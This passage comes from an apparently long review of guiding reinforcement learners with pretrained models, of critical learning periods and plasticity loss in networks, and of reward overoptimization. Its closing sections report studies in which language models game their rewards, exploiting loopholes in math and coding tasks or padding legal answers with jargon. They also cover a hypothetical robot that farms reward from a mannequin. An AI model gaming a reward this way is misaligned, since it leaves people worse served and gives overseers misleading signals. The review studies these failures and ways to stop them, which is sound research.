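Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, made the weight of the guidance depend on the learner's progress. After each attempt, a small vision-language model looks at frames from the recording and fills in a short form about what went wrong. The robot arm then earns extra reward for getting closer to the goal and for moving toward states that fit the diagnosis. The extra reward applies only while the task is still undone, and its weight is

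ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min) × (1 − P)

where P measures progress from 0 to 1. Since ρ_min is above zero, the guidance never disappears completely.

P is either the recent success rate or the square of the share of steps that the image model scores as bringing the arm closer to the goal, whichever is larger. If that share is 80%, P is at least 0.64, even if the arm has never succeeded.

The system rewards changes in closeness to the goal, as potential-based shaping does, but it first passes each change through tanh, a function that compresses large values. As a result, the rewards no longer always cancel when the arm moves toward the goal and back. Ignoring discounting, two steps of 0.5 toward the goal receive 0.46 each, while a single step of 1 back loses only 0.76. The arm could gain 0.16 each time it repeated this loop, so there is still a reason to fade the guidance.

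The table shows average success rates in percent on ten simulated tasks from the Meta-World collection and four from the Fetch collection. FuRL is an earlier method that adapts an image–language reward to the task during training.

| Training signal | Meta-World, fixed goals | Meta-World, random goals | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 37.0 | 49.8 | 34.2 |
| Task reward plus a pretrained image–language reward | 28.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
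| FuRL | 76.0 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| LaGEA | 80.0 | 70.4 | 51.7 |

The paper reports gains over FuRL of 5.3%, 9% and 17%. These are relative gains, equal to 4.0, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points.

The second row matters most for the proposal. Adding a pretrained reward directly to a correct one hurt performance, as it did in Müller and Kudenko's experiments. The average success rate fell, and the success rate for opening a door dropped from 50% to zero.

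LaGEA differs from the system in that row in many ways besides fading, so fading alone does not explain its advantage. On a few tasks, Chowdhury and colleagues removed either the adaptive weight or one of the two extra rewards. The full system did 19% better than the best of these reduced versions, so the adaptive weight probably helps.

### Advice about actions

A pretrained model can also suggest actions rather than score behavior. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to propose actions for moments from a learner's recent experience. Their system, VARL, pulls the policy toward these proposals early in training and stops at a fixed step, which on most tasks was step 30,000 of up to 500,000. The reward stays the same throughout, so bad advice can slow learning but cannot change which behavior is best.

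VARL learned faster than the same algorithm without advice, especially where rewards were rare. In one comparison, GPT-5 gave advice on only 1,500 moments in total, while two methods that train a reward model on a vision-language model's judgments used 250,000 and 640,000 samples. VARL did about as well as these methods on two tasks and better on a third.

The researchers also varied the cutoff on a drawer-opening task. Stopping at step 20,000 lost some of the early benefit but let the policy settle sooner, while stopping at step 40,000 made it harder for the policy to improve on the advice. The differences were small, so they are weak evidence for any particular cutoff. With VARL, a real robot arm also learned to reach a target after about 3,000 interactions or fewer. If the usual cutoff applied, the arm learned this while still getting advice, so the result is little evidence about the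 effect of withdrawing advice.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, fade the guidance gradually while a learned component gains influence. Their agent updates its policy using the advantage A, which measures how much better an action turned out than the value function expected. When rewards are rare, the value function has almost nothing to forecast at first, so A is close to zero for most actions. MIRA therefore uses

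ηA + ξU

where U measures how closely the agent's moves match stored plans. A language model writes the first plans, and the agent replaces them when it finds better ones. Over training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0.

This resembles the handover formula, with a value function as the learned evaluator, except that MIRA's value function learns from the task reward and never from U. The guidance helps the value function indirectly, by leading the agent to places where it can learn something, much as a chick's predisposition brings it close to a hen.

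Nourzad and Joe-Wong measured this indirect help by training agents with different values of η, the weight on A, and finding when their results began to differ. Before that point, A carries too little information for its weight to matter. The results diverged at iteration 131 without guidance and between iterations 81 and 113 with it, so the temporary signal made the learned evaluator useful sooner.

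MIRA clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on four puzzles in which the agent sees only part of a grid. On an easier puzzle, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually caught up, so MIRA's guidance only sped up learning.

On a harder puzzle with a key, a door and distracting objects, MIRA queried a language model about 30 times and reached the same final performance as LLM4Teach, which made more than 500 queries. A method that turned a language model's plans into a shaping reward led early but leveled off below both. In a shorter paper, *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) tested agents on new layouts of a similar puzzle. LLM4Teach succeeded 97.0% of the time and their own method 95.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Light guidance requires fewer queries, but these results provide no evidence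 that heavier guidance did lasting harm.

Poor guidance did more damage early in training than late. When the model Gemma 3 wrote the first plans, it recommended checking the door after every pickup, and the agent performed poorly. In another test, the researchers switched to a less reliable adviser late in training and stopped filtering its suggestions. Learning slowed, but the final return dropped only slightly. Because the two tests used different advisers, they can't show exactly how much timing matters. They do suggest that lowering the weight to zero may not undo the effects of bad early guidance within the same training run.

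### How much does the removal time matter?

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the removal time more widely in *RISE-RL*. They trained language models to write, chat, and answer questions about health and science. Each question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. For a question from a pregnant traveler, one criterion might be that the answer recommends seeing a doctor before the trip. A second language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

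If a model never meets a criterion in the rubric, the reward cannot reinforce meeting it. RISE-RL therefore adds hints to the question, naming up to five important criteria that the model often misses. It keeps the hinted answers that score above the average unhinted answer and trains the model to produce them without the hint. The hints stop at a chosen step, and training continues with the rubric reward alone.

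The table shows how a 14-billion-parameter model scored when the hints stopped at different times. The average covers three health benchmarks, including HealthBench.

| Hints stop at step | Average score | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hints) | 70.85 | 57.92 |
| 20 | 72.00 | 58.51 |
| 40 | 72.39 | 59.26 |
| 60 | 73.11 | 59.44 |
| 100 | 71.99 | 59.15 |
| Never | 71.06 | 55.96 |

Keeping the hints throughout training eliminated nearly all of the average benefit and left the HealthBench score about two points below training without hints. Removing them anywhere between steps 20 and 100 gave a better average than keeping them throughout or never using them. The best removal time is less certain, because the researchers repeated the evaluations but do not report retraining the model for each removal time.

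The researchers chose to remove the hints at step 60 because that was about when the gap in score between hinted and unhinted answers leveled off. On a smaller model, they tried a simpler rule, which removes the hints once the reward has risen by 0.1 from its starting value. This rule worked about as well as removal times chosen by hand for each task, scoring 59.50 versus 59.44 on writing and 64.54 versus 63.10 on science.

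All these results concern removing hints. The judge, itself a pretrained language model, supplies the reward throughout training. RISE-RL is therefore good evidence for temporary guidance, but it keeps the kind of pretrained reward that the proposal would withdraw.

### Why withdrawal sometimes fails

Hou and colleagues also retrained models with an older method, RuscaRL, and got a very different result. RuscaRL also puts criteria into the prompt as hints, but it trains on answers produced with and without hints together, comparing their rewards within one group. In the two training runs they examined closely, the reward collapsed after about 100 steps, when most of the hints disappeared, and recovered only partly over the remaining 400 steps.

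Some decline is unsurprising, because the earlier answers came from a model that could read the criteria. But hints do not explain why the 14-billion-parameter model's creative writing score fell from 64.9 before training to 42.8 after training with RuscaRL, since no version had hints during that test. This result comes from a rival team's reproduction of the method, which followed the original configuration.

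The sudden withdrawal may not be to blame. RISE-RL also stops its hints in a single step, and VARL stops its advice the same way. The caregiver in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments left just as suddenly, and the agent with a reward model kept working.

What the learner practiced beforehand may be a better explanation. RISE-RL trains on plain questions throughout and uses hinted answers only as additional examples, whereas RuscaRL rewards the model partly for answers it can give only with help. When Hou and colleagues changed their own method to compare hinted and unhinted answers in one group, it did worse on all four benchmarks. They suggest the mismatch between hinted and unhinted practice as one possible cause of the collapse.

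If they are right, how fast w(t) falls matters less than whether the household robot has ever worked without the detector. The robot's designers could let the evaluator supply the whole reward in some practice sessions while the detector is still available, and restore the detector if the robot's behavior gets worse.

### When the reward comes from the learner

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had a language model supply part of its own reward. The model works on text-based tasks, such as buying a suitable product in WebShop, a simulated online store. Before each action, it writes a short verdict on whether it is making progress. The verdict helps it choose the action, and it can also count as a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1:

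total reward = task reward + λ × sum of the verdicts' rewards

λ is 0 for the first 40 training steps, so the verdicts serve only as advice. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and falls back toward 0 by step 80.

The researchers compared this schedule with simpler ones on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They appear to have used WebShop, since two of the scores match the main results for that benchmark. The first row comes from those main results.

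| Use of the verdicts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| Advice only | 49.2 |
| Advice, and full reward from the start | 39.7 |
| Advice, and reward from step 40 without later fading | 53.2 |
| Advice, and reward on the full schedule | 56.3 |

Counting the verdicts as reward from the start removed more than half the benefit of having them as advice. Starting at step 15 or 25 also did worse than starting at step 40. The evidence for fading the reward out at the end is weaker, because the difference is only 3.1 points.

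The same network writes the verdicts and learns from the total reward, so it can increase that reward by judging its own actions favorably. An attempt in WebShop can last 15 actions. If success earns a reward of 1 and λ is 1, a failed attempt with 15 positive verdicts earns 1.5, while a successful purchase in four actions earns at most 1.4. For a related reason, Wang and colleagues fade out the verdicts' reward at the end so that the final policy is optimized for the real task.

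The evaluator's verdicts became more useful during training. The researchers kept the policy from step 40 fixed and gave it verdicts from different stages of training. It succeeded 18% of the time with verdicts from step 10, 25% with those from step 40 and 27% with those from step 80. Since the policy was the same each time, the improvement must come from the evaluator.

An evaluator prepared in advance worked less well. Wang and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters to teach a small model to judge recorded attempts at household tasks in a text game. The small model got better at judging the recordings, but training became unstable when its judgments were used as the reward. They think the recordings no longer resembled the situations the policy reached as it changed. The household robot's image model might have the same problem, since it learned from pictures of other homes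 and never saw the situations the robot creates.

These results support the part of the proposal that delays the learned evaluator's influence until its judgments have improved. They do not support relying on the evaluator permanently, because the schedule also withdraws its reward and leaves the task reward to determine the final behavior. In the caregiver experiments, a learned reward model did continue to guide behavior, but it had learned from a caregiver who was never wrong. The household robot's evaluator would have to both learn from a detector with systematic errors and then guide the robot with no task reward to correct it.

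## Do deep networks have critical periods of their own?

The household robot's designers can choose when to lower the detector's weight w(t), but they may not fully control how long the robot's evaluator can keep learning. So far, plasticity has meant the learning rate η(t), which the designers set, but a network can also become harder to change while η stays the same. If this happened during the robot's first month, the family's later corrections would have less effect than the designers expected.

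### Blurred and upside-down images

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to sort photographs into ten categories. They imitated a cataract by shrinking each photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again, which removed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs, or passes through the training data, they switched to sharp photographs and trained for another 160 epochs.

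Networks whose training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs never became as accurate as a network trained only on sharp images, and the worst made about three times as many errors. When the blur lasted just 40 epochs, it did the most damage if it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none if it began much later. Kittens' sensitivity to having one eye covered for 10 to 12 days changes with age in a similar way.

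Some other early errors had no lasting effect. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs recovered quickly once they were trained on upright ones. So did networks first trained with shuffled category names, with every cat labeled a truck, for example. Training first on random noise instead of photographs did cause lasting damage, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues reason that blur is worse because a network learns from it that photographs contain no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise.

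The filters in the networks' first layers support this explanation. After training on sharp images, many of them responded to fine detail. After a long period of training on blurred images, they were all smooth, and later training on sharp images did not produce filters for fine detail. An upside-down photograph contains much the same edges and textures as an upright one, so the lower layers can stay roughly as they are while the higher layers adjust.

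The damage from blur may be less permanent than it first seemed. In the main experiment the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 60 it was about 16% of its starting value, and the networks had to recover in much smaller steps. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the falling rate is not the whole cause. But that constant rate was only a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate, so the steps may still have been too small for the networks to recover.

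Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and restored the learning rate to its original value when the blur ended, which almost closed the accuracy gap. Restoring the rate worked less well when only some categories had been corrupted early on. The networks then confused those categories with others, although their overall accuracy could remain high. The robot's mistake about mannequins is similarly limited to particular kinds of objects.

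### Fisher information

To see what changes inside a network, Achille and colleagues measured its Fisher information, which indicates how strongly the output depends on the weights. For a single weight it is

F = average of (slope of log p)²

where p is the probability that the network gives to an answer, and the slope is the rate at which log p changes as the weight changes. The average covers all the training images and the answers the network might give, in proportion to their probabilities. A small change δ in the weight alters the output probabilities by about ½Fδ², on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Adding up F over many weights gives a figure for a layer or for the whole network.

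Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slowly, so it does not simply measure how much a network has learned. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell along a similar curve. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network first builds strong connections and later discards redundant ones, after which it can no longer easily redistribute the work among its layers.

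Measurements of individual layers fit this account. In a network trained on sharp images, the middle layers held most of the information. Early blur shifted the information toward the higher layers. When the blur ended early, the information partly moved back to the middle layers, but when the blur lasted until epoch 100, the distribution hardly changed afterwards. Turning the images upside down did not affect the distribution.

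The fall in total Fisher information is weaker evidence, because Fisher information also drops when a network becomes more confident. For a network with one weight and an input of 1 that gives probability p to "person", the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A falling total can therefore accompany a critical period without causing it. Pawlak's result also suggests that larger steps can undo much of what has settled.

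### When two inputs compete

The robot's evaluator can use both sight and sound, but a detector that uses only camera frames may train the evaluator to rely on sight. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied how an early imbalance between two inputs affects a network. They cut each photograph in half, sent the halves through separate pathways and combined the results. For the first part of training, they blurred the right half.

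When the right half was blurred for long enough, the units near the network's output responded only to the left half, even after 180 more epochs with both halves sharp. Accuracy suffered less, because one half of a photograph is often enough to recognize what it shows. In another test, the two halves came from different photographs at first, and each unit ended up responding to only one side.

The loss was more serious when the task required both inputs. The researchers trained a network to recognize actions from two frames of a video, which together reveal movement. Showing it frames from unrelated videos for a short period early in training lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%. A network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of each frame with help from the other was much less affected. The reconstruction task trained it to connect the two frames without relying on the action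 labels.

### How depth turns a head start into dominance

Biologists often attribute critical periods to chemical changes that reduce plasticity. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) tested whether learning alone could produce them. They studied networks whose layers only multiply and add, which have no built-in drop in plasticity and are simple enough to describe with exact equations.

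Suppose that two pathways, A and B, can both carry a useful feature, and that their strengths, K_A and K_B, have to add up to 1. Each pathway has D layers with one weight q per layer, so its strength is K = q^D. A change in one weight affects the output in proportion to the product of the other weights in the pathway, which is q^(D−1). Training therefore changes each weight at the rate

q^(D−1) × (1 − K_A − K_B)

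The bracket is the error that remains, and both pathways share it. Since D weights change at once, the strength of the pathway grows at the rate

D × K^(2 − 2/D) × (1 − K_A − K_B)

With one layer, the exponent is 0, so both pathways grow equally fast whatever their strength. With two layers, growth is proportional to K, so a pathway fifty times stronger grows fifty times faster. More layers increase this advantage further.

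For example, let both pathways start at 0.01, and block B until A has reached 0.5. The equations then give these final strengths:

| Layers in each pathway | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

Without the block, each pathway would have ended at 0.5. The temporary block has a lasting effect because A removes the error that B needs to learn from. By late in training, both pathways have learned the feature and little error is left, so a block does almost nothing. The critical period therefore ends even though the learning rate never changes.

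The network's answers are correct in every row, because the two strengths always add up to 1. The early block affects only which input the network relies on. This would matter for the robot when the preferred input failed, for example if somebody called from the next room and the evaluator had learned to ignore sound.

Kleinman and colleagues studied lasting errors with a second problem, in which a network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table, such as one of viewers' film ratings, from 2,000 known entries. This is possible when a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. The network first learned a table with ten patterns, then one with five. If the first phase was long, a three-layer network kept some of the extra patterns, which helped it fit the known entries of the new table but gave wrong values for the missing ones.

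Whether this happened depended on the structure and amount of data. A first table with two or five patterns did no harm. Neither did one with ten, provided the network was given 3,000 or 4,000 entries of each table, because few wrong explanations fit that many entries. This suggests that plentiful corrections can overcome a robot's poor early training. The risk is greatest when the corrections are few and also consistent with what the detector rewards.

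Early training on a nearly correct target can hold a network back. In *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) trained a small network to imitate a slightly altered version of another network for a million steps, then the correct version for four million. Its progress stalled earlier than that of a network trained only on the correct version for four million steps. They think the first network's units had not yet specialized when the task changed. These results are preliminary, and a stalled network might recover with more training.

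### Early experience in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner faces a further difficulty because its behavior determines what it experiences next. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define primacy bias as a learner's tendency to fit its first experiences too closely and then learn poorly from later ones. In an extreme test, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. The robot still had not recovered after almost a million further steps of ordinary training.

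In a less extreme experiment, the researchers made nine updates per step, and the robot again learned poorly. They then gave all of the robot's experience to a new network with random weights, which soon performed nearly as well as possible. The experience therefore contained what a learner needed, but the old network could no longer use it.

To remedy this, the researchers reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals, but kept the replay buffer, the store of past experiences. Performance dropped after each reset and usually recovered within a few thousand steps. On a set of simulated movement tasks, resets raised the average score over the middle half of the results from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Emptying the buffer as well greatly harmed performance.

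At the handover, the robot's buffer would still contain the detector's high scores for serving the mannequin, because a buffer normally stores the reward for each step. A reset policy would relearn the same mistake from those records, so the designers would first have to replace the stored rewards with the evaluator's scores.

Researchers now tend to treat primacy bias as one form of a broader decline called plasticity loss. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) described a similar problem, "capacity loss", in which networks trained by reinforcement learning become less able to fit new targets. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work focuses less on early overfitting and more on measurable causes inside the network.

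*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three of these causes. Some units "die", which means they output zero for every input and so receive no signal that could change them. Weights can also grow so large that an ordinary update changes them by only a tiny fraction. Features can become so similar that the network has few distinct ones to build on. These causes do not always occur together, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as still unknown.

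If early overfitting were the only cause of lost plasticity, the robot's designers would only need to train the evaluator carefully in the first month. If networks gradually lose plasticity whatever they learn, the designers would have to maintain the evaluator for as long as it is supposed to accept corrections. *AltNet* points out that full resets cause sharp drops in performance, which would be risky in a home. One alternative is to keep several networks and reset them one at a time.

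### Tests in language models

Researchers can use language models to test directly whether successful learning always ends a critical period. People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, and adults who stop using their first language rarely forget it completely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) looked for both effects in two types of model with about 130 million parameters. They trained some models on German or Finnish first and then on English, and others on both languages together, with the same amount of text.

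Neither effect appeared. Models that started English late generally learned it at least as well as models trained on both languages from the start. When training on the first language stopped, the models quickly forgot nearly all of it, even with eight times as much training on each language.

The researchers could produce both effects artificially. After training the models on the first language, they added a penalty for changing the weights, which was largest for weights with high Fisher information. The models then retained more of the first language and learned the second less well. Reduced plasticity is therefore enough to create a human-like critical period, but ordinary training did not reduce plasticity enough to create one in these models.

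Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, seem to contradict this result. They trained models with 100 million to one billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then on a mixture that was three quarters English. At every size, these models ended up worse at predicting English than models that began with English. However, English made up 87.5% of the training updates for the models that began with it, and only 37.5% for the others. Models trained on English alone also did best in Constantinescu and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible if the amount of English matters more than when the models see it.

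A smaller experiment by Harwani and Zheng gives clearer evidence that the order of training matters. They trained image classifiers on random labels, then for four times as long on mostly correct labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, even though they had forgotten most of the random labels. Very wide networks were almost unaffected, apparently because they could learn the new task with units that had been little used for the old one. A quarter of the later updates still used random labels from a new set, so the damage may partly depend on continued noise.

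Their remedy, "exposure therapy", replaces some early updates with examples of what the model will learn later. Replacing 30% of all updates this way improved the language models' English and their average performance on both kinds of text. It also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%, which probably explains part of the gain. The same idea would take little effort to try in the robot. Including a few correctly labeled mannequins in the evaluator's training data from the first day would encourage it to learn the difference while it was still easy to change.

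*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that plasticity loss sets in later in larger GPT-type models but does not disappear. The paper also reports signs of it even when the mixture of training text stayed the same throughout.

A similar difficulty can arise when training switches from one method to another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, studied language models that first learn to imitate example answers and are then trained with reinforcement learning. After too much imitation, the models became overconfident in their word choices and often improved little in the second stage. A model that nearly always gives the same answer rarely tries others that might earn a higher reward. This is a reason to stop training the robot's policy on the detector's reward before the policy has nearly stopped exploring, although the study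 examined imitation rather than a detector's reward.

### Traces that behavior does not reveal

Early training can also leave a trace in a network without limiting what it learns later. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modeled children who are adopted into another country and forget their first language. They trained speech recognition models on one language, then switched completely to another, for instance from German to French. The learning rate did not fall after the switch.

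Within 4,000 updates, the models recognized German about as poorly as if the German recordings had been shuffled at random. Their accuracy in French reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models that had never heard German. But the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound still held traces of German. When the models relearned German, they needed 14% fewer steps than models that knew only French. Models that had switched from English to French had almost no such advantage, so the advantage came mainly from German itself. Replacing the lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed much of the advantage.

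The robot's detector could leave similar traces after w reaches zero, as extinguished habits do. The German traces made relearning somewhat faster, but they neither made the models produce German unprompted nor noticeably impaired their French.

How long the robot's mistake would last depends on how the detector has affected the robot's perception. If the evaluator can already distinguish mannequins from people and has only attached the wrong score to one of them, the mistake resembles the shuffled category names, which the image classifiers soon unlearned. The comparison is imperfect because shuffled names still require a network to distinguish all the categories, while a detector that gives mannequins and people the same score provides no reason to distinguish them. If the robot's perception developed mainly under that reward, it might never learn the details that separate the two, and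 the result would be closer to the effect of early blur.

The designers can reduce this danger by training perception on something other than the detector's score, such as predicting missing parts of a scene or connecting sight with sound. They can also use a vision network that has already learned fine detail. Raising η when the family's corrections begin might help too, though it could erase useful things the evaluator has learned.

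These experiments measure perception and skill, and in most of them the later training supplied the correct answers. They do not test whether a learner keeps pursuing an early goal after the reward for it ends.

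## Does stopping a reward early prevent the learner from gaming it?

The main reason to end the detector's influence is that a learner gets better at exploiting a fixed reward the longer it trains on it. In its first week, the household robot learns to fill a glass without spilling and to hold it out to a human-shaped figure. Both skills help the family and raise the detector's score. Later, the robot discovers that the mannequin in the hall is closer to the kitchen than the person in the garden. If it can make six trips to the mannequin in the time it takes to reach the garden once, and every delivery scores 0.9, it scores 5.4 by serving the mannequin and 0.9 by serving the person. Further training then raises its score but makes it less helpful, because it learns to bring water to the mannequin instead of the person.

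Researchers call this reward overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If true quality rises before it falls, designers can benefit from the detector and avoid the gaming by stopping at the peak.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, to serve as imperfect proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the "gold" score from the large reward model.

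They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged and picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n. Either way, the answers drift away from those the model originally gave. KL divergence is a standard measure of this drift. With d as its square root, the gold score changes by

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

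where α reflects the early benefit and β the damage that builds up with distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and has disappeared when d is 4. Beyond that, the answers are worse than at the start, although the proxy score is still rising.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores. A larger language model did not game the proxy noticeably sooner. A penalty on drift, a common safeguard, made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve the score at any given distance, so in this setup it worked much like stopping early.

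*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on rubrics. A cheap judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the cheap judge's score rose.

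The decline can be much steeper. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on math problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. The reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, and the model eventually lost all its ability to solve problems without the loophole. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy was already falling at the first three checkpoints.

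| Task | Peak or earliest true score | Later true score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 31.2% near step 240 | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| Science questions | 67.5% near step 200 | About 46% at step 600 |
| Math with a loophole | 0.505 | 0.190 after one pass through the data, 0 after two |
| Legal reasoning | 0.500 at step 15 | 0.333 at step 45 |

Stopping at the peak would have saved about three points on the medical questions and more than 20 on the science questions. The legal model may have had no useful early phase. Its checkpoint scores come from only 84 questions, so the first small drop could be chance. But by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

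### Why some rewards produce no peak

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward can also lead to steady improvement, or to a decline followed by improvement. Errors in the reward matter when they favor the wrong behavior, but a detector that scored every outcome 0.2 too high would still rank them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one would do no harm.

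In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained learners in small simulated worlds, such as grids with randomly chosen rewards, using proxies that differed from the true reward to varying degrees. The true reward rose to a peak and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it does not predict how often real detectors cause this problem.

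Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. All possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of it the further it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which still raises the proxy but can lower the true reward.

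For the household robot, the length of the day sets one such face. At first, the robot is often idle, so it can learn to serve both the family and the mannequin more often. Once its day is full, each extra delivery to the mannequin replaces one to a person.

### A rule for stopping, and what it requires

This geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know that the true direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's direction. Let φ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the direction in which the policy is moving. Each unit of movement then raises the proxy by cos φ times the fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true direction lies another θ away, at φ + θ from the movement. If φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, further training could lower the true reward. This happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, so training should stop once

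proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × fastest possible gain

Training stops earlier when θ is larger, meaning the detector is less trustworthy. It stops when the rate of progress falls to 17% of its maximum if θ is 10 degrees, 50% if θ is 30 degrees, and 87% if θ is 60 degrees.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. Setting the bound too large loses more reward, and setting it too small can remove the protection altogether.

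The robot's designers could estimate θ by having people score a sample of situations correctly. If the sample came from homes without mannequins, θ would probably be too small, and the rule could let training continue after the robot had begun to prefer the mannequin.

A related result concerns reward models that learn from comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the true gain cannot exceed

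σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the chance that an answer is relevant to a given question, and σ the spread in the answers' true quality. Raising K above roughly log(pM) brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Since this limit grows only with the logarithm of the data, ten times as many comparisons add just 2.3 to it. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

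Errors in this model's comparisons are random, so more comparisons bring the reward model closer to the truth. But the robot's detector is consistently wrong about mannequins, and more labels from it wouldn't correct that error, so designers who set K by the number of labels could allow too much training.

### Setting a time or watching for trouble

A fixed stopping time is risky even after a trial run of the training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming tasks with known loopholes, using 33 training recipes across 325 runs. They recorded the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts first exploited the loophole. This step varied between recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point.

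When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to predict the typical step in five others, they were off by 23.5% on average. Their simulator, which learned from ten runs of a smaller model, was off by 11.3%. They also used it to find an order of tasks that allowed almost twice as much training before exploitation became dominant. Going from easy tasks to hard ones made exploitation worse. Such forecasts need example runs where someone can recognize the gaming, so the robot's designers would have to do practice runs in homes with mannequins.

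The designers could also watch for trouble during training by having each family member report every evening how many glasses of water they had received. If the detector's count of deliveries rose while the reported total fell, that would be a clear warning. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which ends training after several declines in a row on an outside test and restores the best earlier version. The rule was evaluated on artificial curves modeled on those of Gao and colleagues, so the rise and fall it is meant to catch were built into the data.

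Some evidence also comes from real training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector flagged reward hacking produced better chatbots than the standard procedure, with or without a penalty on drift. An outside check that is too slow or expensive to serve as the reward can still be good enough for deciding when to stop.

### Making the reward harder to game

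Yang and colleagues blame overoptimization partly on the reward never changing. Once a model finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized", every later step reinforces it. They therefore leave out a random part of the rubric at each step. The science score still fell from nearly 70% to about 53% at step 600, compared with 46% for the full rubric. Stopping near step 200 would have preserved much more of the score.

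The robot's designers could similarly alternate between several descriptions of helping, but this would do little to solve the mannequin problem if the image model matched the mannequin to every description.

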